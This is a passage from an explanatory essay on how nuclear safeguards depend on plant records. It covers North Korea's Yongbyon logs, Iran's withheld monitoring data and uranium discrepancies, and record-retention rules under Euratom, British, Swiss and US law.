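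The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that the inspectors had been unable to take samples properly. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

North Korea had offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, from the storage pond. The IAEA refused because nobody would be able to tell which part of the core a rod had come from. Inspectors could still monitor the fuel, but they had lost *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken chain of records, seals and surveillance that would have connected each rod to its position in the core. A trustworthy record of those positions, made during unloading, would have preserved much of the fuel's value as evidence.

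### The reactor's papers

In 2008 North Korea handed over the kind of records that the IAEA had sought in 1992. It did so during the six-party talks on its nuclear programme with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. According to the U.S. State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008), a US delegation received the records in Pyongyang on 8 May, and they dated back to 1986. Dawn's *N Korea takes important step to N disclosure* reported 18,822 pages in 314 volumes. Sung Kim, the US diplomat who brought them back, said they appeared to be complete, according to The Washington Times (2008).

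The Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation* describes the documents North Korea delivered as daily logs, production notes and receipts from the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Analysts could use the daily logs to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had made. A visitor to Yongbyon who asked about the fuel's burn-up was told, "you know the power and the operating times, you can calculate it," according to slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). By Albright's formula, this type of reactor makes about 0.9 g of weapons-grade plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. At his estimate of 25 megawatts of heat, the reactor would make 22.5 g a day and take about 356 days at full power to make 8 kg.

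Analysts could then compare the result with North Korea's declaration. *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) interpreted the roughly 30 kg that North Korea had reportedly declared as plutonium already separated from fuel. Later press reports put the declared amount at about 37 or 38 kg. The difference is probably the 6 to 7 kg still in the reactor's fuel, which a figure for total production would include. US estimates of the stockpile reportedly ranged from 35–40 kg to 50–60 kg.

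US intelligence had independently observed the 1989 shutdown, so it offered another test of the logs. Genuine logs should record the shutdown and whatever the staff did to the fuel.

Analysts could also compare the papers with the swipe samples from 1992. The State Department expected the papers to cover "all three reprocessing campaigns", but did not say when those campaigns took place. North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least twice since 2002, so the three were probably the declared campaign of 1990 and two later ones. In that case the papers would omit the suspected campaigns of 1989 and 1991, so their agreement with North Korea's 1992 declaration would prove very little.

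### Uranium on the pages

In June 2008 The Washington Post reported fresh traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages of the records, according to Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*. The 5-megawatt reactor used natural uranium, so the traces raised suspicion that North Korea also had a secret enrichment programme.

The uranium particles could have had an innocent source at Yongbyon, where a Soviet-supplied research reactor had used uranium enriched to 80%. The particles' age mattered because that reactor had received no new fuel since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old* (2009) relayed a claim by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that one particle, from a set found on the documents and on samples of aluminium tubes, dated from mid-2004. If that was correct, the particle could not have come from old Soviet fuel. But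 US intelligence agencies disagreed about the evidence, and a particle on a page does not show where someone enriched the uranium or how much they made.

### Why the checks stopped

Siegfried Hecker, a former head of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had visited Yongbyon that year, thought inspectors could establish North Korea's plutonium production with high confidence if the country cooperated. He thought that, as well as examining the papers, they would need to analyse the waste and measure how much plutonium remained in the plant's equipment.

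North Korea submitted its declaration in June 2008 but rejected the first US proposals for verifying it. In September it threatened to resume reprocessing, and in October US officials announced a verbal agreement on verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*. At talks that December, North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples. It expelled the remaining IAEA inspectors the following April.

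North Korea had thus accepted a review of its papers but not the measurements that could expose a false entry. According to *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022), little is publicly known about what the review found. Analysts had to check the papers mostly against each other and against earlier intelligence, whereas South Africa had let inspectors compare its archive with its plants and materials.

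### Nuclear archaeology

*Nuclear archaeology* means estimating past production from physical traces, such as samples from a reactor's structure. At Yongbyon, the graphite may be the most useful source. Greg Webb of Global Security Newswire reported in October 2008 that the operators had replaced the fuel repeatedly but had never removed the graphite.

Neutrons change the isotopes of trace impurities in a reactor's graphite at predictable rates. Analysts can take several hundred samples from across the core, estimate how many neutrons each spot has absorbed, and calculate how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that this method can estimate the total without other information. Researchers applied it to the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales in the 1990s, and Rademacher and Göttsche revisited that case in *Forensic Measurements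 for Nuclear Archaeology* (2024). Inspectors could not check AI compute the same way, because a finished calculation leaves no comparable trace in a chip.

The graphite can be used to estimate only the total amount of plutonium the Yongbyon reactor has made. If the estimate is 38 kg, with an error of 5%, or about 2 kg, a declaration that omitted 10 kg would fail the test, but one that omitted 1 kg would probably pass. Even an exact total would not show when the operators had removed the fuel, how much of it they had reprocessed, or how much plutonium had gone into the waste. Records can supply those details, and the graphite limits how much plutonium a forger could leave out of them undetected.

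Reprocessing waste preserves more of the sequence, because its isotopes reflect both the burn-up of the fuel and the time since it left the reactor. The 2024 article on fissile-material inventories works through a simplified, hypothetical case in which a state declares one campaign that produced plutonium unsuited to weapons, but its waste comes from two. The hidden campaign was 30 years ago, with a fuel burn-up of 800 megawatt-days per tonne, and the declared one was ten years ago, with a burn-up of 1,800. The method recovers both dates and both burn-ups from calculated values for several isotopes.

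Analysts can use Bayesian inference to estimate past nuclear activity from waste measurements. They start with a range of possible histories, calculate the waste each would produce, and give more weight to the histories that best match the measurements. Reliable records of the declared campaign narrow the range, which reduces uncertainty about the hidden campaign. *Nuclear archaeology with reprocessing waste* (Jung, 2026) presents a version of this approach for reconstructing how a reactor operated.

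When analysts combine records with physical measurements, a false record that they treat as reliable can bias their estimate towards the false history. Göttsche (2024), in *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives*, recommends first checking whether the documents are consistent with each other, then using physical measurements to verify them. It also seems prudent to run the analysis without the records and see whether the estimate changes.

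The approach still requires access to the waste, which North Korea refused. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) considers looking for hidden waste from outside a building by detecting the neutrinos it emits. A five-tonne detector 25 metres away would need roughly two to five months to detect waste from a full Yongbyon core, containing about 8 kg of plutonium before reprocessing. At 100 metres it would need 10 to 40 years, mainly because of neutrinos from the operating reactor nearby, so inspectors would still need a good idea of where to look.

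Records can also be badly wrong when nobody intends to deceive. The United States estimated in 1996 that its weapons programme had lost 3.4 tonnes of plutonium to waste, and later raised the figure to 12.7 tonnes. Britain's defence ministry found that many of its early records no longer existed and that some surviving figures lacked units.

Reistad and colleagues tested how much could be learned from ordinary operating records at JEEP II, a Norwegian research reactor that closed in 2018. They compared a paper chart of water temperatures with a digital file of radiation detector readings. For one week in 2010, the records showed that the reactor had run for the equivalent of 4.68 days at full power. Operators had also noted the readings in a handwritten logbook at least once an hour, which provided a third record.

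The researchers found no regulation on how long to keep such historical records. Most had survived, but the available paper charts covered only 2008 to 2013. The researchers also warned that the staff who could interpret the records were retiring, and that digital files need continual maintenance.

They published the digital file's *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents that would almost certainly change if the file did. Anyone can use the hash to check that the file is the same one they opened in July 2021, but not to tell whether someone had altered it in the previous 11 years.

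## Iran: records kept by the state but withheld from inspectors

The IAEA's own cameras in Iran recorded some of the information it needed, but from February 2021 Iran did not let the agency see the recordings. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors asked for operating records and received few.

The cameras were part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran's parliament later passed a law that ended the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021. On the same day, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never brought into force.

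### The February 2021 understanding

Two days before the deadline, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" with the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI). Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, published the joint statement. Under it, the IAEA would continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months, and Iran would keep applying its comprehensive safeguards agreement in full. Neither side published the annex containing the details.

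The AEOI explained the main terms in a statement carried by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2021). Iran would record data from some of its activities and monitoring equipment, and keep the data in Iran for three months without giving the IAEA access. If the sanctions were fully removed in that time, Iran would share the data. Otherwise it would "erase them forever". The Arms Control Association reported the same terms.

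Murphy's *IAEA Chief Grossi Describes Black Box-Type Deal Reached with Iran* reports Grossi's description of the deal, under which data would be collected immediately but the IAEA would see it only later. Unlike air accident investigators, who do not normally need the airline's permission to open a black box, the IAEA needed Iran's permission to see the data. Iran made access conditional on the lifting of sanctions, which the IAEA had not imposed and could not lift.

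On 24 May 2021 Iran and the IAEA extended the storage by one month, to 24 June, and agreed that the equipment would keep recording until then (IAEA, 2021). In September another joint statement let inspectors service the equipment and replace its storage media, which stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. A broken seal would have shown that someone had opened the media, but the seals gave the IAEA no right to watch the recordings.

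In June 2022 Iran decided to remove all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the JCPOA.

### Why later records could not fill the gap

The IAEA (2025) reported that, because of the removal, it had lost continuity of knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows (two of the main centrifuge parts), heavy water (which some reactors need), and uranium ore concentrate. It added that this knowledge could not be restored.

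These items fall outside the ordinary nuclear accounts and the five-year rule, so the IAEA had relied on the extra monitoring to follow them.

Suppose inspectors counted 5,000 rotors on their last visit. Several years later, the workshop shows them a log with 2,000 new rotors and 300 scrapped ones, and they count 6,700 rotors in the plants, which matches the log. If the workshop had really made 2,400 and hidden 400, the log and the count could be the same. A false entry about uranium often conflicts with another figure, as in the uranium-235 balance for South Africa's pilot plant, but a workshop can make extra rotors without taking anything from a stock that inspectors measure. Invoices for raw materials might reveal the extra rotors if inspectors could get them from someone other than the workshop.

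The stored recordings could have helped with the period from February 2021 to June 2022, if Iran had handed them over complete and unaltered, but not with the period after Iran removed the cameras. In 2023 Iran installed nine cameras that it describes as going beyond its safeguards obligations, but they could not record what had happened before then. If inspectors return, they can count the centrifuges that Iran shows them and use that count as a new baseline. The count would be a minimum, because nobody could show that Iran had presented every centrifuge.

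Iran's legal position on the cameras is fairly strong. Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA (2025) argued in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* that the extra monitoring was voluntary and depended on the success of the JCPOA. The mission added that Iran had continued the monitoring for a year after the American withdrawal, despite receiving nothing in return. The IAEA itself classes the equipment as JCPOA-related, and it mainly objects to the consequences of removing it.

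Iran makes the same argument, less convincingly, about *modified Code 3.1*, a rule in its Subsidiary Arrangements that requires it to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, calling it another voluntary measure. The IAEA (2021) replied that a state cannot change its Subsidiary Arrangements unilaterally and that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. Iran had accepted the rule in 2003, 12 years before the JCPOA.

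### The uranium at Jabr Ibn Hayan

A much older dispute stems from the Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratories (JHL) in Tehran, where Iran carried out undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000 to convert uranium, including into metal. Iran declared the leftover material in 2003 and 2004, and the IAEA has kept it under seal since 2003.

In August 2011 inspectors measured the natural uranium metal and waste at JHL and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared. SLDinfo's *Iran Approaches Israel's "Zone of Immunity"* reported that Iran told the IAEA it could provide neither the records of the experiments nor the people who had worked on them. It was unclear whether the records no longer existed or Iran was withholding them. In mid-2012 an American envoy complained that Iran had still not supplied the information the IAEA wanted. In August 2012 diplomats told Reuters that less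 uranium might be missing than the IAEA had thought.

Butt (2014), in *The Case of the "Missing" 19.8 kg of Iranian Uranium*, argued that no uranium had been missing. The waste drums had been under seal for years, and the IAEA had reported no tampering. Uranium in mixed waste is hard to measure because metal, plastic and other rubbish can shield it from the instruments. In Butt's view, the IAEA had merely compared an old estimate with a new one. The difference was only about 0.2% of a significant quantity, which is 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

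The seal shows that nobody took uranium out of the drums after 2003, but not how much they held when the inspectors sealed them. Suppose a laboratory starts with 100 kg of uranium, makes 30 kg of metal and declares 70 kg in its waste. The books balance. If the waste contains only 60 kg, then 10 kg went somewhere else before the drums were sealed, and the false figure will stand for as long as they stay shut. The laboratory could have overstated the amount deliberately or measured it with a poor instrument.

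Iran later sent the material to its Uranium Conversion Facility at Isfahan to be dissolved, which should have made it easier to measure. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes what followed:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Iran declares that it has dissolved 302.7 kg of natural uranium. The IAEA verifies the work and finds a discrepancy in the amount. |
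| February 2024 | Iran corrects its accounting reports, which settles the discrepancy at Isfahan. The IAEA tells Iran that the waste from JHL therefore held less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003–2004. |
| May 2024 | The IAEA tells Iran that the balance of the metal experiments includes material unaccounted for, and that measurement errors cannot explain it. |
| August–September 2024 | The IAEA presents a larger figure for the missing amount. |
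| October–November 2024 | Iran rejects the result and asks to revise the Isfahan reports again. The IAEA refuses. |

The correction at Isfahan meant that uranium was again unaccounted for at JHL. If the waste contained less uranium than Iran had said, more of the uranium used in the experiments had to be somewhere else. This would explain why Iran asked to revise the Isfahan figures, since a higher figure there would shrink the gap at JHL. The IAEA answered that the settled figure matched its own measurements.

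The February 2025 report does not give the missing amount or its margin of error, so outsiders cannot check the claim that measurement errors are too small to explain it. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), which covers a fuller report from that May, the IAEA now thought that the experiments had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal. It assessed that in 2003 Iran had used some of this metal at another site, Lavisan-Shian, to make neutron sources of a kind that can start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. The agency could not tell whether the rest was still missing, had been used up or had been mixed with declared material.

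If that is right, Butt's comparison with a significant quantity is irrelevant. Ten kilograms of natural uranium is far too little to enrich for a bomb, but the neutron sources needed only small amounts of metal.

Iran's mission replied that there was no imbalance at JHL, because the material had been under IAEA seal until Iran dissolved it. This reply has the same weakness as Butt's argument. The mission also called the claims about neutron sources new and unsupported, and complained that the IAEA relied on information from Israel. The complaint about Israel is stronger against the account of how Iran used the metal than against the material balance, which rests on the IAEA's own measurements.

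Iran also argued that the matter was closed. In December 2015, the IAEA's Board noted a final assessment of Iran's past activities and ended its consideration of the item. But the IAEA made the measurements behind the present discrepancy in 2022, and closing a Board agenda item does not correct an inaccurate declaration.

The best evidence now would be the weights of the uranium used in each experiment, the yields of metal, and the analyses behind the 2003–2004 waste declaration. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, so Iran had a duty to keep records of the experiments even though it hid the experiments themselves. A five-year retention period for the last experiment would have ended in 2005. On the broader reading of INFCIRC/153, under which a plant must keep source data for material it still holds, Iran should have kept the waste analyses much longer, because the waste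 was still in its inventory.

Iran levelled the Lavisan-Shian site in 2003 and 2004. In 2022 the IAEA stopped treating the site as an outstanding issue, with its questions still unanswered, because Iran was giving the agency little information, the site was gone and too much time had passed. The agency did not withdraw its finding that Iran had used undeclared uranium there.

### After the attacks of June 2025

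On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA, which had carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024, stopped its inspections and by the end of June had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

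On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In Cairo that September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that Iran then let inspectors into undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power station and the Tehran Research Reactor, but not the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution in which it asked for information on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

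The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. The agency has since returned only to Bushehr, in June and September.

The IAEA therefore has only an estimate of Iran's enriched uranium from before the first attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the total on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg. Of this, 834.4 kg was in various other forms and the rest was uranium hexafluoride:

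| Enrichment | Uranium as hexafluoride | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the most highly enriched uranium. They estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's information, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records. That 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate was good for the date it covers.

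Under an older goal, the IAEA aimed to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. They do not know how much of it survived the attacks or where it is. Some of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance.

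The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge of this uranium too, but it has not described the loss as permanent. If the cylinders are intact, inspectors can find and weigh them, measure the uranium's enrichment, and compare the total with the 2025 estimate. Uranium that leaked out or remains in wrecked equipment will be harder to account for. Records of any cylinders Iran moved would help, as would the plants' logs for the last days before the attacks, if they survived the bombing.

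The IAEA also knows very little about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but the IAEA could not check this because it did not know the plant's exact location. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had still not seen it in November.

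### Security and the law

Since the attacks, Iran has mainly argued that normal inspections depend on normal conditions. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and the threat of more had made safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November that Iran would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to protect the confidentiality of its work. Iran said it remained firmly committed to applying safeguards once conditions allowed.

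The security concern is reasonable. A report stating where each cylinder of uranium enriched to 60% is stored would also be a list of targets, and Iran has little reason to trust that the report would stay secret. Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear facilities.

The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented but maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agreement requires Iran to submit a special report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their material. The IAEA reminded Iran of this in November 2025, but Iran has not provided the report. The agency has told Iran that without reports and access, it cannot rule out diversion of the material. This is not a finding of diversion, and Iran points out that the IAEA has never made one.

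Iran's argument is least convincing for the facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not damage. The IAEA lists 13 of them and had inspected most for years, so another visit would not reveal any new locations to an attacker. Iran showed in late 2025 that visits to some of them were possible. In its November 2026 report, the agency encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the Board meeting that followed, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

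### The duty to keep and the duty to produce

Iran's safeguards agreement requires its plants to keep records and separately gives inspectors the right to examine them. A state can meet the duty to keep records while refusing to show them to inspectors, and the 2021 understanding formalized this for the JCPOA data.

Inspectors learn that a state refuses to produce a record as soon as they ask for it, while they may not discover for years that a plant has failed to keep one. But withholding a record gives the state time to learn what the inspectors already know before it decides whether to release the record, change it or say that it no longer exists. The state can also demand something in return, as Iran did when it sought sanctions relief.

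The five-year retention period keeps running while inspectors are shut out. Iran could therefore lawfully destroy a plant log from June 2021 in June 2026, when the IAEA was asking for access and not getting it. It could destroy a log from June 2025 in June 2030. If Iran readmitted inspectors after that, it could give them every record the agreement still required it to keep and still have almost nothing to show them from the months around the first attacks.

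## Longer periods in European, British and other national law

Safeguards agreements require plants to keep records for at least five years, but governments can require longer, and both Euratom and Britain have done so. Euratom kept the five-year period but changed when it starts in 2025, and Britain set a period of 30 years in 2026. Euratom's change makes a bigger difference than Britain's for material that stays in one place for decades.

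### Euratom: as long as the material is there

Euratom's regulations bind the operators of nuclear plants directly, so member states don't have to write the record-keeping duty into their own laws. Regulation 302/2005 required operators to keep their accounting and operating records for at least five years. Like paragraph 53 of INFCIRC/153, it didn't specify when the five years began.

*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced it. Under Article 9(2), operators must keep all records related to nuclear materials while the materials are in the installation and for at least five years after they leave, "unless agreed otherwise".

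The new rule largely settles that the operator must keep a drum's original measurements for as long as the drum is in store, which is open to argument under INFCIRC/153. The rule also seems to cover calibrations. A tank's calibration relates to every batch measured in the tank, so the operator would have to keep it until five years after the last of those batches had left.

The wording is less clear about which materials have to be gone, because "the nuclear materials" could mean the batch that a record describes or all the nuclear material in the installation. The first reading is more natural, since the article refers to records "related to" the materials. Under the second reading, a power station would have to keep the records of its first fuel delivery until five years after it had shipped its last spent fuel.

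In a bulk plant the two readings may differ little in practice. Once a plant has dissolved a batch of plutonium and mixed it with others, nobody can say when the last gram of that batch left. Some of it may be stuck in a pipe or a glovebox, as happened at the fuel plants in Tokai and Cadarache. A cautious operator would keep all its records until workers had cleaned out the plant.

The regulation counts a geological repository as an installation, and defines disposal as putting material there without intending to retrieve it. If the material never leaves, the five-year retention period never starts, and somebody has to keep the records indefinitely. The words "unless agreed otherwise" presumably let the Commission and the operator avoid this, but they do not specify who has to agree or require the agreed period to be longer than the standard one. The Commission can also settle details for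 each plant in "particular safeguard provisions", which it adopts after consulting the operator and the member state.

The list of operating records is longer than the one in INFCIRC/153. It includes:

- an up-to-date list of items and their locations
- the results of quality checks on the accounting system
- what the staff did to investigate each discrepancy
- in bulk plants, the tests they used to decide whether a material balance was acceptable
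- the isotopic composition of plutonium, with its decay products and the reference dates, if the plant records these for its own purposes

The working group at Tokai needed information like the last item to calculate how much plutonium had decayed before the plant measured it. Commission inspectors also have a right to the original operating records, and to copies if they give a reason. INFCIRC/153 mentions only examining records.

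The Commission's reasons for changing the retention rule are hard to find. The recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a European law, mention growing quantities of nuclear material, new technology, and a wish to reduce the burden on operators by matching the rules to how sensitive each material is. They don't mention retention, and a longer period doesn't obviously reduce anyone's burden.

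One likely explanation is that the drafters were making an implied duty explicit. The same article requires operators to be able to substantiate all their accounting declarations from their records. An operator who declares in 2040 that a drum holds 2 kg of plutonium needs the original measurement to support that declaration, whatever the minimum retention period is. If so, the new rule mostly requires what careful operators were already doing for material in store, and its main change is that they must keep the records for five years after the material leaves.

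### Britain: from five years to 30

Britain left Euratom's safeguards system at the end of 2020, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over. *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* kept the five-year minimum and specified that it runs from the date the operator first recorded each item of information. This rule is easy to apply, but an operator could discard a drum's measurements after five years even if the drum was still in storage. The same paragraph of the regulations required the operator to be able to substantiate what it told ONR.

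The amended rules (Statutory Instrument 2026 No. 835) took effect in July 2026, according to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026). The consultation draft of the UK government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) replaced "five" with "30" in the paragraph on operators' records and did not change the event that starts the period. It made the same change for waste records. Ministers later changed the transitional rule, but said they were extending only the retention time, not the range of records.

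The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards* consultation paper, published in August 2025, gave two reasons for the change. It would align the safeguards rules with condition 6(2) of the nuclear site licence, which already requires sites to keep records for 30 years. It would also provide more comprehensive data for dealing with any issues that arose. The paper doesn't give an example of such an issue or explain why 30 years would be enough.

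The licence condition's 30-year period probably comes from British liability law rather than from safeguards. That law allows claims for injuries from a nuclear accident for up to 30 years, and ONR guidance lists helping with claims for damage to health from radiation among the condition's purposes for keeping operating records. Cancers and false declarations can both take decades to emerge, but there is no particular reason why they should require records to be kept for the same length of time.

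Another licence condition is closer to a safeguards concern. If nuclear matter is stolen, lost, jettisoned or abandoned, the licensee must keep the record for 50 years from that event, according to the same ONR guidance. But those 50 years start only when someone knows about the loss, and a safeguards inspector worries mostly about losses that nobody has recorded.

### What the operators said

The consultation ran from 29 August to 24 October 2025 and drew 13 responses, eight of them from site operators. Eleven respondents answered the question about retention. Seven agreed with the change, two disagreed, and two did not know or gave no answer. The UK government published these figures in April 2026 in its response, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026).

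Several respondents asked what to do about records they had already destroyed. The government replied that it did not expect anyone to retrieve them, and that it would limit the duty to records operators still held immediately before the new regulations came into force.

A law can't restore records that have already been destroyed, so Britain will not have a full 30 years of records for a long time. The oldest record that an operator was certain to hold in July 2026 dated from July 2021. Unless operators voluntarily kept older records, the archive will not reach back 30 years until 2051. Operators could also lawfully destroy older records in the little over ten months between the start of the consultation and the new law, though there is no sign that any did so because of the coming law.

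The objection is also hard to reconcile with the government's argument that the change would disrupt nobody because operators were "already expected to keep records for 30 years". If that was true of every operator, none should have had gaps. Part of the explanation may be that the licence condition covers documents and records made under the licence. An operator could have concluded that its safeguards ledgers came under the safeguards regulations instead. The condition also lets ONR approve other periods.

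Some operators have no site licence. The safeguards regulations have a category for places with less than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, mostly universities and companies, and one respondent pointed out that the licence condition doesn't apply to them. For these places the minimum actually rose from five years to 30. The government answered that they were unlikely to have separate accounts for retained waste. That answer addresses the waste records but not the ordinary accounting and operating records, which the change also covers.

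Another respondent asked whether 30 years was long enough for conditioned waste (waste fixed in a material such as glass or cement), which might be stored for longer. The government's published reply discusses stock lists but does not answer the question. The question would not arise under the Euratom rule, which requires records to be kept for as long as the waste is there.

### Carriers and brokers

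Britain still requires carriers and temporary storage agents to keep their records for only five years, although it extended the period for others who handle nuclear material. The government argued that a longer period would burden them unnecessarily, because the operators at either end keep records of the same transfers and the information would survive anyway.

This is true if the operators' records are honest. A carrier's receipt is useful to an inspector mainly because the carrier is neither the shipper nor the receiver. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the weapons programme's figures for highly enriched uranium with the enrichment company's ledgers, but both organisations belonged to the same state. Records from a separate haulage firm would have been better evidence than either. After five years, an inspector who doubts a British transfer will have to rely on the two plants'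 records.

The amendments also removed the requirement for intermediaries, such as brokers who arrange supply contracts, to keep any records. The reason was again that operators' records were sufficient, and all the respondents who addressed the removals agreed with them. Inspectors in Britain therefore have many more years of operators' records to examine, but fewer copies held by anyone else.

### Switzerland and the United States

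Switzerland requires plants to keep records for ten years, twice the international minimum. If that period starts when the plant makes a record, the Swiss rule has the same weakness as the old British one, although the problem arises later. If it starts when the material leaves, the rule is stricter than Euratom's.

The United States uses several retention periods. Under § 75.24 of the NRC's regulations, plants must keep the records required for IAEA safeguards for at least five years. Under Part 74, which covers the NRC's domestic accounting system, the period depends on what the record shows. A licensee must keep records of receipts and physical inventories for as long as it has the material, and for three years after transferring or disposing of it. It must keep records of transfers to others until the NRC terminates its licence.

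This means the record of where a drum went could last for half a century, while the record of what was in it when it arrived may be gone three years after it leaves. That makes sense for tracing lost or stolen material, which is a large part of a domestic regulator's job, but it is less useful for checking whether an old declaration was accurate.

The Commerce Department has its own regulations for companies that must report under the Additional Protocol, for example because they make centrifuge parts. Part 786 requires them to keep the documents behind each report for three years from the date the report was due or the date they submitted it, whichever is later. The model Additional Protocol sets no retention period, so Part 786 fills a gap. Counting from the report rather than from the record's creation also has the advantage of keeping records longer. A company that makes a part in January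 2026 and reports it early in 2027 must keep the production record until early 2030, about four years.

Unlike INFCIRC/153, Part 786 also bars a company from destroying a record that the department or another authorised agency has requested, even after the three-year retention period ends, unless that agency gives written permission. A rule like this would have made a difference in Iran's case, where the five-year retention period continued to run while inspectors waited for access.

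### One drum of plutonium

Suppose a plant receives a drum containing 2,000 g of plutonium in October 2026, includes it in a stocktaking in October 2035, and ships it to another plant in October 2046. In October 2050 an inspector asks the first plant about the drum. The table shows when each rule would first have allowed the first plant to destroy its records.

| Rule | Receipt and measurements, 2026 | Stocktaking, 2035 | Shipment, 2046 |
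|---|---|---|---|
| Five years from the record (Britain until July 2026) | 2031: gone | 2040: gone | 2051: survives |
| Ten years from the record (one reading of the Swiss rule) | 2036: gone | 2045: gone | 2056: survives |
| Possession plus three years, but transfers until the licence ends (US Part 74) | 2049: gone | 2049: gone | Survives if the licence is still in force |
| Presence plus five years (Euratom since 2025) | 2051: survives | 2051: survives | 2051: survives |
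| 30 years from the record (Britain since July 2026) | 2056: survives | 2065: survives | 2076: survives |

In the table, "gone" means that the plant could lawfully have destroyed the record, though it might have kept it. The first row also applies to Regulation 302/2005 and to § 75.24 if their five years start when the plant makes the record. If the Swiss ten years start when the drum leaves, the plant must keep all three Swiss records until 2056. The Commerce Department's rule isn't in the table because it covers a different kind of record. If it did apply to the shipment, with a report due early in 2047, the plant could lawfully have destroyed the supporting papers early in 2050, some months before the inspector asked.

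The shipping record survives under every rule in the table, but it may not help much. A plant has little reason to open a sealed drum and measure the contents again before shipping it, so the 2046 shipping record probably repeats the 2026 figure.

Suppose the second plant opens the drum in 2050 and finds 1,820 g of plutonium, 180 g less than was recorded in 2026. If a tenth of the plutonium was plutonium-241 in 2026, about 138 g has since decayed into americium. (This ignores the much slower decay of the other isotopes.) Someone could have removed the other 42 g of the shortfall, about 2% of the original amount, or the laboratory could have overstated the plutonium in 2026.

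The second plant can estimate the decay by measuring the americium, provided nobody has purified the plutonium since. Because the plant can't repeat the 2026 measurement, the inspector needs the old sample analysis and its calibration records for the remaining 42 g. Only the Euratom rule and the new British one require the first plant to still have them.

If the inspector had asked two years later, in 2052, the Euratom rule would no longer have required the first plant to keep its records. The plant's five years would have run out in 2051, even though the drum still existed at the second plant, because Euratom's period depends on whether the material is in a particular installation, not on whether it still exists. The British plant would have had to keep the 2026 measurements for another four years.

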